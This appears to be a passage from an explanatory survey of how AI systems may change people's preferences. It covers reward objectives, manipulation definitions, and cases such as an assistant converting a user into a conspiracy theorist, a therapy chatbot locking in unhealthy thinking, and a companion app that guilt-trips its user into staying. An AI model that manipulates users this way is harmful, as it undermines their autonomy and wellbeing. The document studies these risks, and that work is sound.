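All but one of the eight add up rewards over time, although Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute this way of measuring a life. Some argue that the shape of a life matters too. On that view, years of struggle that end in success might be better than early success followed by years of decline, even if the good and bad moments add up to the same total.

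The final-reward objective scores every step by the person's state at the end, θ<sub>H</sub>:

U<sub>final</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> R<sub>θ<sub>H</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>).

The rationale for final reward is that people judge best in hindsight, because they refine their wants over time. But the assistant can then choose who judges it by converting Bob. Under real-time reward, conversion becomes worthwhile only at the third step, because natural Bob objects to it. Under final reward, it is worthwhile after a single step, because converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100, while natural Bob would have scored inaction at 10.

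Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore win approval by flattering the reader or hiding information. To make the comparison, they have to treat writing a single answer as a course of action that changes the reader's cognitive state, which they admit stretches the idea of preference change.

In Derek's case, the best policy under final reward is to encourage him to write at every step except the last. This appears to work because Derek regains his ambition once he is no longer a poet. He then approves of all the time he spent on poetry, although he disliked it at the time.

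### Lock-in under the first self

If the last self is too easy to influence, the first may seem safer, because the assistant had no chance to change it. The initial-reward objective is

U<sub>initial</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>).

Later changes of mind do not affect the scoring, so the assistant would seem to have no reason to cause them. This objective resembles a common plan for training AI systems, in which developers learn a model of what someone wants and then optimize the system's behavior over long simulated conversations.

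Carroll and colleagues apply the plan to a therapy chatbot. Its user, Charlie, initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. After learning this, the chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Holding Charlie to his earlier state is called reward lock-in.

Lock-in can also occur if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant arrives. Maximizing initial reward then means showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If Bob somehow returned to his natural state and asked the assistant to stop, the best policy by that measure would be to convert him again. Retraining the system on his latest preferences might not help, because by then he might ask for more conspiracy theories.

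A cooking game shows how lock-in can prevent someone from trying new things. A player enjoys putting onions in pots with weight θ and delivering plates of soup with weight 1 − θ. Doing either task makes them like it more, moving θ halfway to 1 after an onion and halfway to 0 after a plate. Someone who starts at θ = 0 cares only about plates, but after handling one onion they are at 0.5. A robot that serves their initial preferences therefore has a reason to keep them away from the onions, even when handling one would improve the team's score.

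### How serving the first self can change it

Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve, when the best way to give someone what they want is to make them want something else. In an example that Carroll and colleagues concede is implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three units and so drinks two. His score by his original standard rises from −1 to 0, the maximum, but by his new standard it is −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

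Derek's case has the same structure. His initial preferences favor a life of poetry, so the assistant encourages him, and he comes to dislike it. He then scores each step at −10, or −1,000 over a hundred steps, and the assistant still has no reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues note that an example could make the later self's scores arbitrarily low.

A present-aim theorist might accept this, since Derek wanted to be a poet even if it meant giving up happiness. But he has no direct way in the model to add "unless I come to hate it." A reward function in a DR-MDP scores states of the world and actions, not changes from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people could express meta-preferences if the reward function scored those changes too.

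A system could instead update its target at every step and plan only for the person's current preferences. That would free Derek, because the assistant would stop encouraging him once he disliked being a poet. If his ambition then returned, the assistant would encourage him again, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. This approach would not help Bob if he were already a conspiracy theorist, because the assistant would be serving the preferences that keep him one.

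### Serving the self who would have existed anyway

To avoid lock-in without letting the assistant choose its judge, designers could use the inaction baseline. The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences that the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing:

U<sub>natural</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ | π<sub>noop</sub>) R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>).

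Suppose Charlie, without the chatbot, would have had a 70% chance of abandoning his unhealthy thinking by the third month. In that month, the objective gives his healthier self a weight of 0.7 and his original self a weight of 0.3, so the chatbot no longer serves only his original self.

However, natural-shifts reward gives no weight to Charlie's healthier self if he would never have recovered on his own, even though a therapy chatbot's purpose may be to help people change. When a person would have stayed the same without the AI, natural-shifts reward gives the same result as initial reward, so it also leads the AI to encourage Derek to become an unhappy poet.

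*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Farquhar and colleagues, distinguishes two causal paths by which an assistant's action can raise its score. The action can change the world, or it can change the person so that later actions score higher. A path-specific objective excludes the second path. Designers mark part of the environment as delicate, and the agent evaluates its plans as if its actions could not affect that part.

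In a simple test, a person is blocking a short path. The agent can take a longer path for a small reward, or push the person into a river and then take the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the delicate state, here the person's position, as fixed when it evaluates its plans. Pushing then has a downside and no benefit, so the agent takes the longer path. If the person is already in the river, it takes the short path, because the objective lets it respond to the delicate state but gives it no reason to change that state as a means to reward.

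In a recommender system, the delicate state would be the users' preferences. The system could respond to a new interest in folk music, but its calculations would count no gain from creating that interest. This removes the incentive to influence preferences deliberately, but the system could still influence them by accident. In the clickbait example, a recommender that treats the reader's trust as fixed predicts a total value of 80 from ten pieces of clickbait, but the first piece destroys that trust, so the actual total is 17.

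Farquhar and colleagues use the term "stability" for the assumption that such side effects are fairly harmless. Carroll and colleagues reply that many real settings do not appear stable, and that Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender system simulation demonstrates this.

Constrained real-time reward deals with side effects by forbidding them. It maximizes

Σ<sub>t</sub> R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>), subject to P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π) = P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>).

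The assistant may serve the person's current preferences in any way that lets those preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This constraint protects Bob and Derek, but it also rules out nudging Diana to exercise and showing Alice evidence that might change her mind about her diet. Nor can the assistant prevent harmful changes that would have happened without it, such as a person becoming steadily more bitter. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies the objective is to do nothing.

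### One step at a time, or one self for all time

The myopic objective looks only at the current step:

maximize R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>) separately at each t.

A myopic system has no reason to invest in changing people, but it can still change them by accident, as in the clickbait example. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, a myopic system will keep him one, because that is what he wants at each step.

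Designers may also build a long-sighted system while believing it is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch during the session. Each choice looked like a single decision, but the total watch time also depended on later recommendations. Suppose the company deploys such a system, retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions, and repeats the process. Each round measures how well the current policy does over whole sessions and then improves on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the process ends with the same policy that reinforcement learning would find by planning the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate, and real services filter and reorder their recommendations, so it is unknown how closely they approach that policy.

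The privileged-reward objective chooses one cognitive state, θ\*, as the standard throughout:

U<sub>privileged</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> R<sub>θ\*</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>).

If one set of preferences is the right one, the assistant should serve it. That set might be what the person would want without cognitive biases or, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Designers would have to guess what such a person would say, because nobody can be put in that state and asked. Even if they choose the preferences well, the person may not come to share them. For example, if θ\* is Derek's ambitious state, the assistant still turns him into someone who hates poetry.

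### Bob and Derek under every objective

The table shows the best policy under each objective, assuming that Bob starts in his natural state and that the horizon is long enough for converting him to be worthwhile under real-time reward. Where several policies tie for best, Carroll and colleagues report the one that seems least desirable. The last row is ParetoUD, which requires agreement among a person's possible selves.

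| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage poetry until the last step, then stop |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged, earlier self | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
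| Privileged, later self | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should leave both men alone, though they say readers may disagree. If they are right, the assistant can't follow a general rule of trusting the earlier self, which gives the wrong answer for Derek, or the later self, which gives the wrong answer for Bob. Only two objectives give the answer they want in both cases, and they do so by having the assistant do nothing.

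A present-aim theorist who thinks that Derek should pursue his ambition would conclude from the table that initial reward gives the right result for both men. But initial reward would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started as one, so its success here depends on when the assistant met him.

### When every possible self has a veto

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy π maximizes EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) for every state θ that the person could reach, where EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) is the total reward expected from π when every step is scored by the person's preferences in state θ. Bob's and Derek's cases are both normatively ambiguous. The best policy for natural Bob never shows him a conspiracy theory, and the best policy for converted Bob always shows him one, so no policy is best for both.

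Maximizing real-time reward can lead the assistant to reject a policy that every self considers best. Suppose a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self that influence produces scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. Over three steps, inaction earns a real-time reward of 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self gives higher scores to both actions.

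ParetoUD takes agreement among selves as its starting point. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable self considers it at least as good as inaction:

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for all θ in Θ.

ParetoUD accepts a passing policy only if it is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Each self compares policies only on its own scale, so the method does not have to compare scores across tastes. It resembles Dixit and Norman's approach of judging an advertisement by both old and new tastes. It also takes a test that Pettigrew proposed for single nudges and extends it to whole policies.

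Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided self thinks the two careers are equally good. The cook and the teacher each prefer their own career, but all three selves think that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to encourage Taylor towards either career, so a developer with a stake in the decision could pick the career that benefits it and still satisfy the objective.

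Agreement like this is rare, and a single dissenting self can block an action. Showing Bob one conspiracy theory is 110 points worse for natural Bob than doing nothing, so it fails however much converted Bob would enjoy it. Tired Diana vetoes the nudge to exercise, and unhappy Derek vetoes the encouragement to write. Inaction always passes because it is at least as good as itself, and in these cases it is the only option that passes.

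Selves who will never exist also have a veto, because the set Θ contains every state that some policy could produce, including states that only a manipulative policy would produce. If natural Bob would enjoy a science documentary but converted Bob would hate it, the assistant could not recommend it, simply because it has the power to convert him. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more potential selves could veto its actions. Designers could exclude the selves that manipulation would produce, but they would then have to define manipulation, and ParetoUD was meant to avoid having to decide which influence is legitimate.

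Kanwal and Tran object that this much caution "collapses alignment into triviality." They argue that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, so a real system would often be told to do nothing. Their premise is slightly too strong. In Taylor's case, inaction is unambiguously desirable but not Pareto efficient, since all three selves would prefer a push towards either career. Their practical point still holds, because an assistant that talks to people about health, work or politics will rarely find an action that every possible version of them would welcome. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and would rather limit how a system may change people than forbid all change.

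Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very conservative. They suggest asking whether anyone should build a system that can do nothing unambiguously good. They also point out that people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a general theory of how to do so, and they hope that AI systems could learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. Acceptable behavior is a lower standard than the best policy, which each of these objectives tries to define.

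### Assistants that anchor a changing population

If many people use assistants that hold them to their earlier preferences, lock-in could affect a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, models this possibility. Each simulated person i has a list of numbers, V<sub>i</sub>, representing their values, and an assistant with its own estimate of those values, M<sub>i</sub>. A third list, E<sub>i</sub>, represents the values that best suit current conditions, and it changes over time. At each step,

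V<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = V<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>soc</sub>(N<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>i</sub>) + α(M<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>i</sub>) + w<sub>learn</sub>(E<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>i</sub>) + noise,

M<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M<sub>i</sub> + λV<sub>i</sub>,

where N<sub>i</sub> is the average of the person's neighbors' values and every term on the right is taken at time t. People therefore move towards their neighbors, towards their assistant's picture of them and towards the values that suit their conditions. The assistant's picture is a running average of their past values.

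| Parameter | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| α | Pull of the assistant on the person's values | 0.1 |
| λ | Speed at which the assistant updates its picture | 0.1 |
| w<sub>soc</sub> | Pull of neighbors | 0.05 |
| w<sub>learn</sub> | Speed at which people adapt to conditions | 0.05 |
| δ | Distance that conditions drift at each step | 0.002 |

The default simulation has 1,000 people and runs for 10,000 steps. Each person has 60 values, 40 about society as a whole and 20 about their own community. A person's utility falls as their values move away from E, and they use the assistant less as its picture of them becomes less accurate.

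The researchers prove that a single person whose conditions drift steadily in one direction eventually lags behind them by (α + λ)/(λw<sub>learn</sub>) steps' worth of drift. With the default settings, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. The lag grows with α, the strength of the pull, so any constant pull makes people worse off in this model. If the assistant's picture of the person never updated, the lag would keep growing.

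A lag of 40 steps at the default speed of drift lowers the utility of a person's values only slightly, from a maximum of 1 to about 0.99 by the model's formula. If α is 0.5, the lag is 120 steps and utility is about 0.89. In either case, the person would have little reason to suspect the assistant, because the distance between their values and the assistant's estimate of them depends only on the speed of drift and on λ. With the default λ, this distance is 10 steps' worth of drift however strong the pull, and the person uses the assistant more than 99% of the time. The researchers call this a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant, which makes its estimate seem more accurate than it is, would make the trap harder to escape.

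Sudden changes do more damage. After a shock to the shared conditions, populations with a stronger pull took longer to regain 90% of their previous utility, and recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a separate simulation of an extreme shock, people with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept relying on their assistants. Faster updating greatly reduced the problem.

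Conditions may also respond to what people value, as when institutions follow public opinion. The researchers find that anchored people then slow the change in conditions too. If institutions move towards average opinion as fast as people adapt (0.05) and assistants have no pull, conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With the default pull, the fraction falls to a third.

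The researchers connect their findings to the work of Pettigrew and Paul. An assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a person's past selves and none to their future ones. It also anchors people to their present values, which may prevent the experiences that would have changed those values.

The main result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The paper calls α "alignment strength," but in the equations it measures how far the assistant pulls people towards their own past values. The theorem would not count against an assistant that faithfully served someone's present values without pulling them anywhere. The model also assumes that society always moves in the right direction. The researchers acknowledge that if norms were shifting towards, for example, weaker protection of human rights, an assistant that anchored people to their earlier values might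 do some good.

One proposed solution is for the assistant to weaken its pull and update faster when a person's values are far from E. In the simulation, this lets people adapt after a shock. Outside the simulation, nobody can observe E directly, so the assistant would need some other signal of which values suit the times. Choosing that signal means privileging one standard, and an assistant with the wrong standard would release people from values they had good reason to keep.

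## Telling manipulation from acceptable influence

Designers might not have to decide which values are best if they could judge an assistant by how it changes what people want, rather than by what they end up wanting. Parents, teachers and friends all shape what we want, and we object to only some of the ways they do it. With a test that identified the objectionable ways, designers could allow an assistant to nudge Diana to exercise but not to convert Bob.

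### Why a ban on all influence fails

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues against a proposal by some researchers to count all intentional influence as manipulation. It gives the example of a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn. Training rewards the system for changing what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. People can also ask for influence, for instance by telling a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

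Therapy raises the same problem, because someone who seeks treatment for an addiction wants the therapist to weaken a desire. Kanwal and Tran add that moral education and public health campaigns aim to change what people want, and that many institutions consider this part of their job.

An assistant will influence people even if it tries not to. If someone asks how to spend a free evening, it has to mention some option first, and refusing to answer also affects what they do. A strict rule can easily rule out everything except inaction, as happened with ParetoUD, which gives every possible self a veto. Inaction can also be wrong. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes.

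Many people would still prefer an AI system that doesn't try to influence them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of survey respondents opposed systems that promote a position. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. These are good reasons to object to a system that takes over a decision or serves someone else's agenda, but weak reasons to object to a tutor whom a student has asked for help.

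### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. Carroll and colleagues examine incentive, intent, covertness and harm, which existing definitions combine in different ways. They find problems with each and do not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. The mathematics system has such an incentive without being manipulative. There is also a very small chance that a newly created system acting at random would manipulate someone without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Removing them could therefore prevent a lot of it, but not all, because language models can also learn manipulative habits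 by imitating human writing.

On one definition, a system intends to influence someone if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. A system can meet this condition without being conscious. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. A definition of manipulation that didn't require intent would include accidents, such as a harmful remark that a system makes once while trying out random actions.

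Intent is harder to identify in a system that learned by trial and error to keep people using it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Inferring it from foreseeable effects resembles legal negligence, and would cover a company that could have foreseen users losing years to mindless scrolling, even if nobody there wanted that.

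Motive can matter even when two actions look identical. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that nudges someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk. The same nudge may be exploitative manipulation if the agent gives it mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirements. The person gets the same message and benefit either way, so a test of this one nudge alone cannot tell the two agents apart. They would behave differently if standing up were good for the insurer but bad for the person.

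Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and does not agree has been coerced. On their account, manipulation would therefore require some concealment. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* holds instead that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. Everyday tactics such as nagging and threatening to sulk support this view. People usually notice them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes both among the tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation.

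Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not understand what it does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) concludes that covertness is a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

On one definition of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires a standard of welfare and an inaction baseline, and both can be disputed. For example, if a user would have become more politically extreme without the system, people will disagree about whether keeping them moderate harmed them.

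A test based on harm also permits manipulation that benefits people. An assistant could get Diana to exercise by lying to her about her medical results, and she might be healthier for it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) holds that a process that bypasses reasoning or consent is an ethical problem even when the goal is desirable.

### Influence through reasoning

The distinction might instead depend on whether an influence works through a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals and succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. It describes manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that undermines the person's ability to reason. This test doesn't depend on whether the person ends up with wise or foolish preferences.

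People can mislead others with true evidence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane and tells them about recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but the friend reasons from them to an exaggerated fear of flying. Other influences bypass reasoning without clearly being manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body can put people off cigarettes without telling them anything new.

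*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes, but rejects, an influential account of manipulation as a kind of trickery. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that is inappropriate by the manipulator's own standards. The story about plane crashes would therefore be manipulation if the speaker knows that flying is safe, but a health campaigner who sincerely thinks disgust is the right response to smoking would not be manipulating anyone by evoking it. The account is harder to apply to an AI system, which may have learned what keeps people talking without having any standards for what they should feel.

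Tests of reasoning also suit beliefs better than tastes. People have to hear jazz to enjoy it and can't be argued into it. An assistant that plays it to them gives them an experience instead of evidence.

### Permission to be changed

Another approach is to let people decide how others may influence them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about which preferences to have and about how their preferences form. They call the second kind preference-change preferences. For example, someone may want to become more patient but not want a machine to make them patient through hidden cues. A permissible change has to respect both kinds of preference. Under the account of autonomy they use, this requirement rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate efforts to change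 one's own character.

An assistant could treat two people differently because they want different things from it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. However, a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason not to ask, or to ignore the answer.

A person's permission does not always make an influence acceptable. Carroll and colleagues warn that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical. A request for help in learning to hate one's neighbors would be an example. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's own wants should not automatically override a strong want. Many people will also have no view about a particular influence until someone asks them.

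Asking what people would permit after calm and informed reflection may not avoid these problems. Franklin and colleagues observe that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so for them calm reflection is another standard that someone else has chosen.

Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, whatever the new values are. The provisional test is how far the person directs the process and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online posts, Ammann argues that the question of legitimacy is pressing because AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change.

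Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects there is something valuable in it and keeps going to concerts until he enjoys them. The other joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, but only the first directed the change. A person who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it falls somewhere in between.

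The two parts of this test can conflict. Someone with an addiction might choose a clinic that will not let them leave for a month. They direct the change by choosing the clinic, but that choice gives up their ability to stop. Ruan also thinks it is important that people can revise their commitments, and warns that an assistant may faithfully pursue a person's stated goal while making them less able to reconsider it.

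### Approval after the change

People often cannot judge a change before they have experienced it, so designers could ask them afterwards. Regret is useful evidence that something went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for those that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments with the assistant's or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me."

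Approval is weaker evidence that a change was acceptable. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but also that some people may really want to defer to the assistant. The ratings do not show what users thought months later.

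Approval does not rule out manipulation, even if it comes much later, because a successful manipulator can produce it, as in Bob's case. Waiting a short time might not restore his independence. Teng and colleagues' chatbot shifted people's moral ratings, and two weeks later the ratings had not returned to their original levels.

Asking people for reasons makes this test more demanding. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) draws on philosophical accounts in which a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission, or resolves a conflict. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the other person, which explains when each should take priority. By this standard, Bob would have to explain what he had overlooked.

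But a manipulator could give him an explanation, and Edelman and colleagues list the difference between genuine moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question.

### The standards of a role

Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet the standards of its role instead of satisfying its user's preferences. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant recognizes that it may not know what a person wants, and it doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It puts the person's underlying values ahead of a passing request and lets those values develop. It also considers other people, so it might refuse to help someone take revenge.

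Developers could train AI systems on people's judgments of how well the systems meet these standards. Tan and colleagues argue that existing training already partly does this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it serves their own interests. They think the people an AI system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards.

Roles help explain why the same technique can be acceptable in one setting and objectionable in another. A tutor may praise a student's persistence so that she comes to enjoy hard problems. A bank's assistant that used similar praise to make a customer enjoy borrowing would be abusing its position.

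The ideal of a good assistant is supposed to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence, but it assumes that distinction when it allows values to change only in "normatively acceptable" ways. For teachers and therapists, their professions' long experience of which methods are acceptable partly fills this gap. AI companions have no comparable tradition, so a company could say that a companion's role is to become as important to its user as possible, and then judge the companion by how well it does so.

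### The Constructive Alignment constraints

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into mathematical constraints. Their system maximizes an estimate of a person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy five conditions. They call these conditions meta-preferences, but describe them as one possible set of normative choices, not as something each user has asked for.

In the model, θ<sub>t</sub> is the person's preferences at time t, in layers from momentary wants to lasting values. The person's beliefs are b<sub>t</sub>, and s<sub>t</sub> combines those beliefs with the state of the world. The course of events up to time T is τ. Each D measures conflict or dissatisfaction, each ε is the amount allowed, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflict less weight.

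| Constraint | Condition | What designers must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> D<sub>coh</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>coh</sub> | How far the person's layers of preference recommend different actions |
| Reflective endorsement | D<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>refl</sub> | How much the person, at the end, wishes that events had gone differently |
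| Bounded influence | Σ<sub>t</sub> Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ<sub>max</sub> for every t | How far the person's preferences are from where they would otherwise have been |
| Epistemic integrity | E[error(b<sub>t+1</sub>)] ≤ error(b<sub>t</sub>) for every belief that shapes preferences | How wrong the person is about relevant facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula | How unsure the system is about what the person wants, and how much control they have over their future |

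Inner coherence is meant to stop a system from creating conflict between a person's wants, for example by feeding a craving that undermines their long-term plans. But the formula counts all of the person's inner conflict, including any from before they used the system. A therapist could therefore exceed the limit even after halving a client's severe inner conflict, while an app that flatters a contented user stays well within it.

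Reflective endorsement uses the preferences the person has at the end, so it has the same weakness as any test of later approval. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring approval over a longer period as an alternative, but every judgment in that period could come after the manipulation.

Epistemic integrity applies to factual errors but not to moral disagreements. It would rule out the true but misleading story about plane crashes, because the story makes the friend's estimate of the danger less accurate. It could also forbid a teacher's useful simplification if that made one relevant belief less accurate for a while.

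When a system is unsure what a person wants, empowerment requires it to protect their options and their ability to reconsider. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly an agent's actions affect which future states it can reach. Kanwal and Tran want the measure to cover a person's future beliefs and preferences too, but they do not say how to calculate it.

### Limits that a slow manipulator can pass

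Bounded influence compares the system's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π<sub>0</sub>. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the system's influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π<sub>0</sub></sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>]),

where E<sub>π</sub> is the average over everything that might happen under π. The total budget is B. Kanwal and Tran describe δ<sub>max</sub> as a limit on the shift in a single step, but the formula limits the person's distance from the baseline at every moment.

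Suppose we measure how much a student likes mathematics, and how much a user depends on a companion app, on scales from 0 to 100. Neither score would change without the AI system. A tutor's first lesson raises the student's score by 8 points, and it stays there. The app raises its user's score by one point a week. We allow each score to be at most 10 points away from what it would have been without the AI system in any week, and we allow these weekly distances to add up to at most 60 over ten weeks.

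| Week | Tutor's distance from baseline | App's distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total for weeks 0 to 10 | 80 | 55 |

The app stays within both limits, while the tutor exceeds the total budget despite changing the student less. This happens because the budget counts a lasting change again every week, so early changes use more of it than late ones. An app that did nothing for nine weeks and then shifted its user by 10 points would use only 10 points of the budget.

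Raising the budget to 80 would let the tutor pass, but the app would still pass. The app would exceed both original limits in week 11, but if its developers started a new ten-week review from the user's current level of dependence, it could pass again. After five reviews, it would have moved her by 50 points. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls it preference laundering when a system gradually builds its own objectives into what its users want.

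A different baseline would change the verdicts. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. If a human tutor would have raised the student's score by 7 points in the first week, the AI tutor's distance is 1 and its total is 10. But a company could compare its companion app with a rival that creates dependence at the same rate, and the app's measured influence would be zero. Choosing the baseline therefore requires a judgment about which influences are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's existing course involves addiction or violence.

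The formula also compares averages, so a system that was equally likely to push someone to either political extreme could leave the average unchanged and pass with a distance of zero.

### Four cases

Consider four AI systems whose training rewarded them for changing what people want, and which would adapt if their methods stopped working.

An AI tutor has a student who only wants to pass an exam. Without telling her, it chooses puzzles that lead her to love mathematics. She could stop at any time but asks for more, and she is now torn between mathematics and the medical career she had planned. In a second case, a man asks an AI therapist to weaken his wish to gamble, and it explains each exercise before he tries it.

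The third system is a companion app that tells its user its makers want her to become attached to it. Whenever she tries to leave, it says it is sad. She knows this is a script, but she feels guilty and stays, and she gradually loses touch with her friends. The last system is Ruth's assistant, which gradually soothes away her six unmet wants without telling her anything false, although she had told it that she hoped to stay interested in the piano.

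All four people are content afterwards, and none has acquired a false belief. The tutor and the therapist each cause a lasting shift of 8 points in the first week, while the app and Ruth's assistant cause a shift of one point a week. The table shows the result of each test on these facts, using the limits from the numerical example and a strict limit on inner conflict.

| Test | Tutor | Therapist | Companion app | Ruth's assistant |
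|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence at all | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| No incentive or intent to influence | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| No covertness | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Depends on theory of welfare | Depends on theory of welfare |
| Works through reasoning | Unclear | Accept | Reject | Unclear |
| Prior permission | Unclear | Accept | Unclear | Reject |
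| Person directs the change and can stop it | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Later approval, including reflective endorsement | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Standards of the role | Accept | Accept | Depends on who sets them | Reject |
| Inner coherence | Reject | Reject | Unclear | Accept |
| Bounded influence | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Epistemic integrity | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
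| Empowerment | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |

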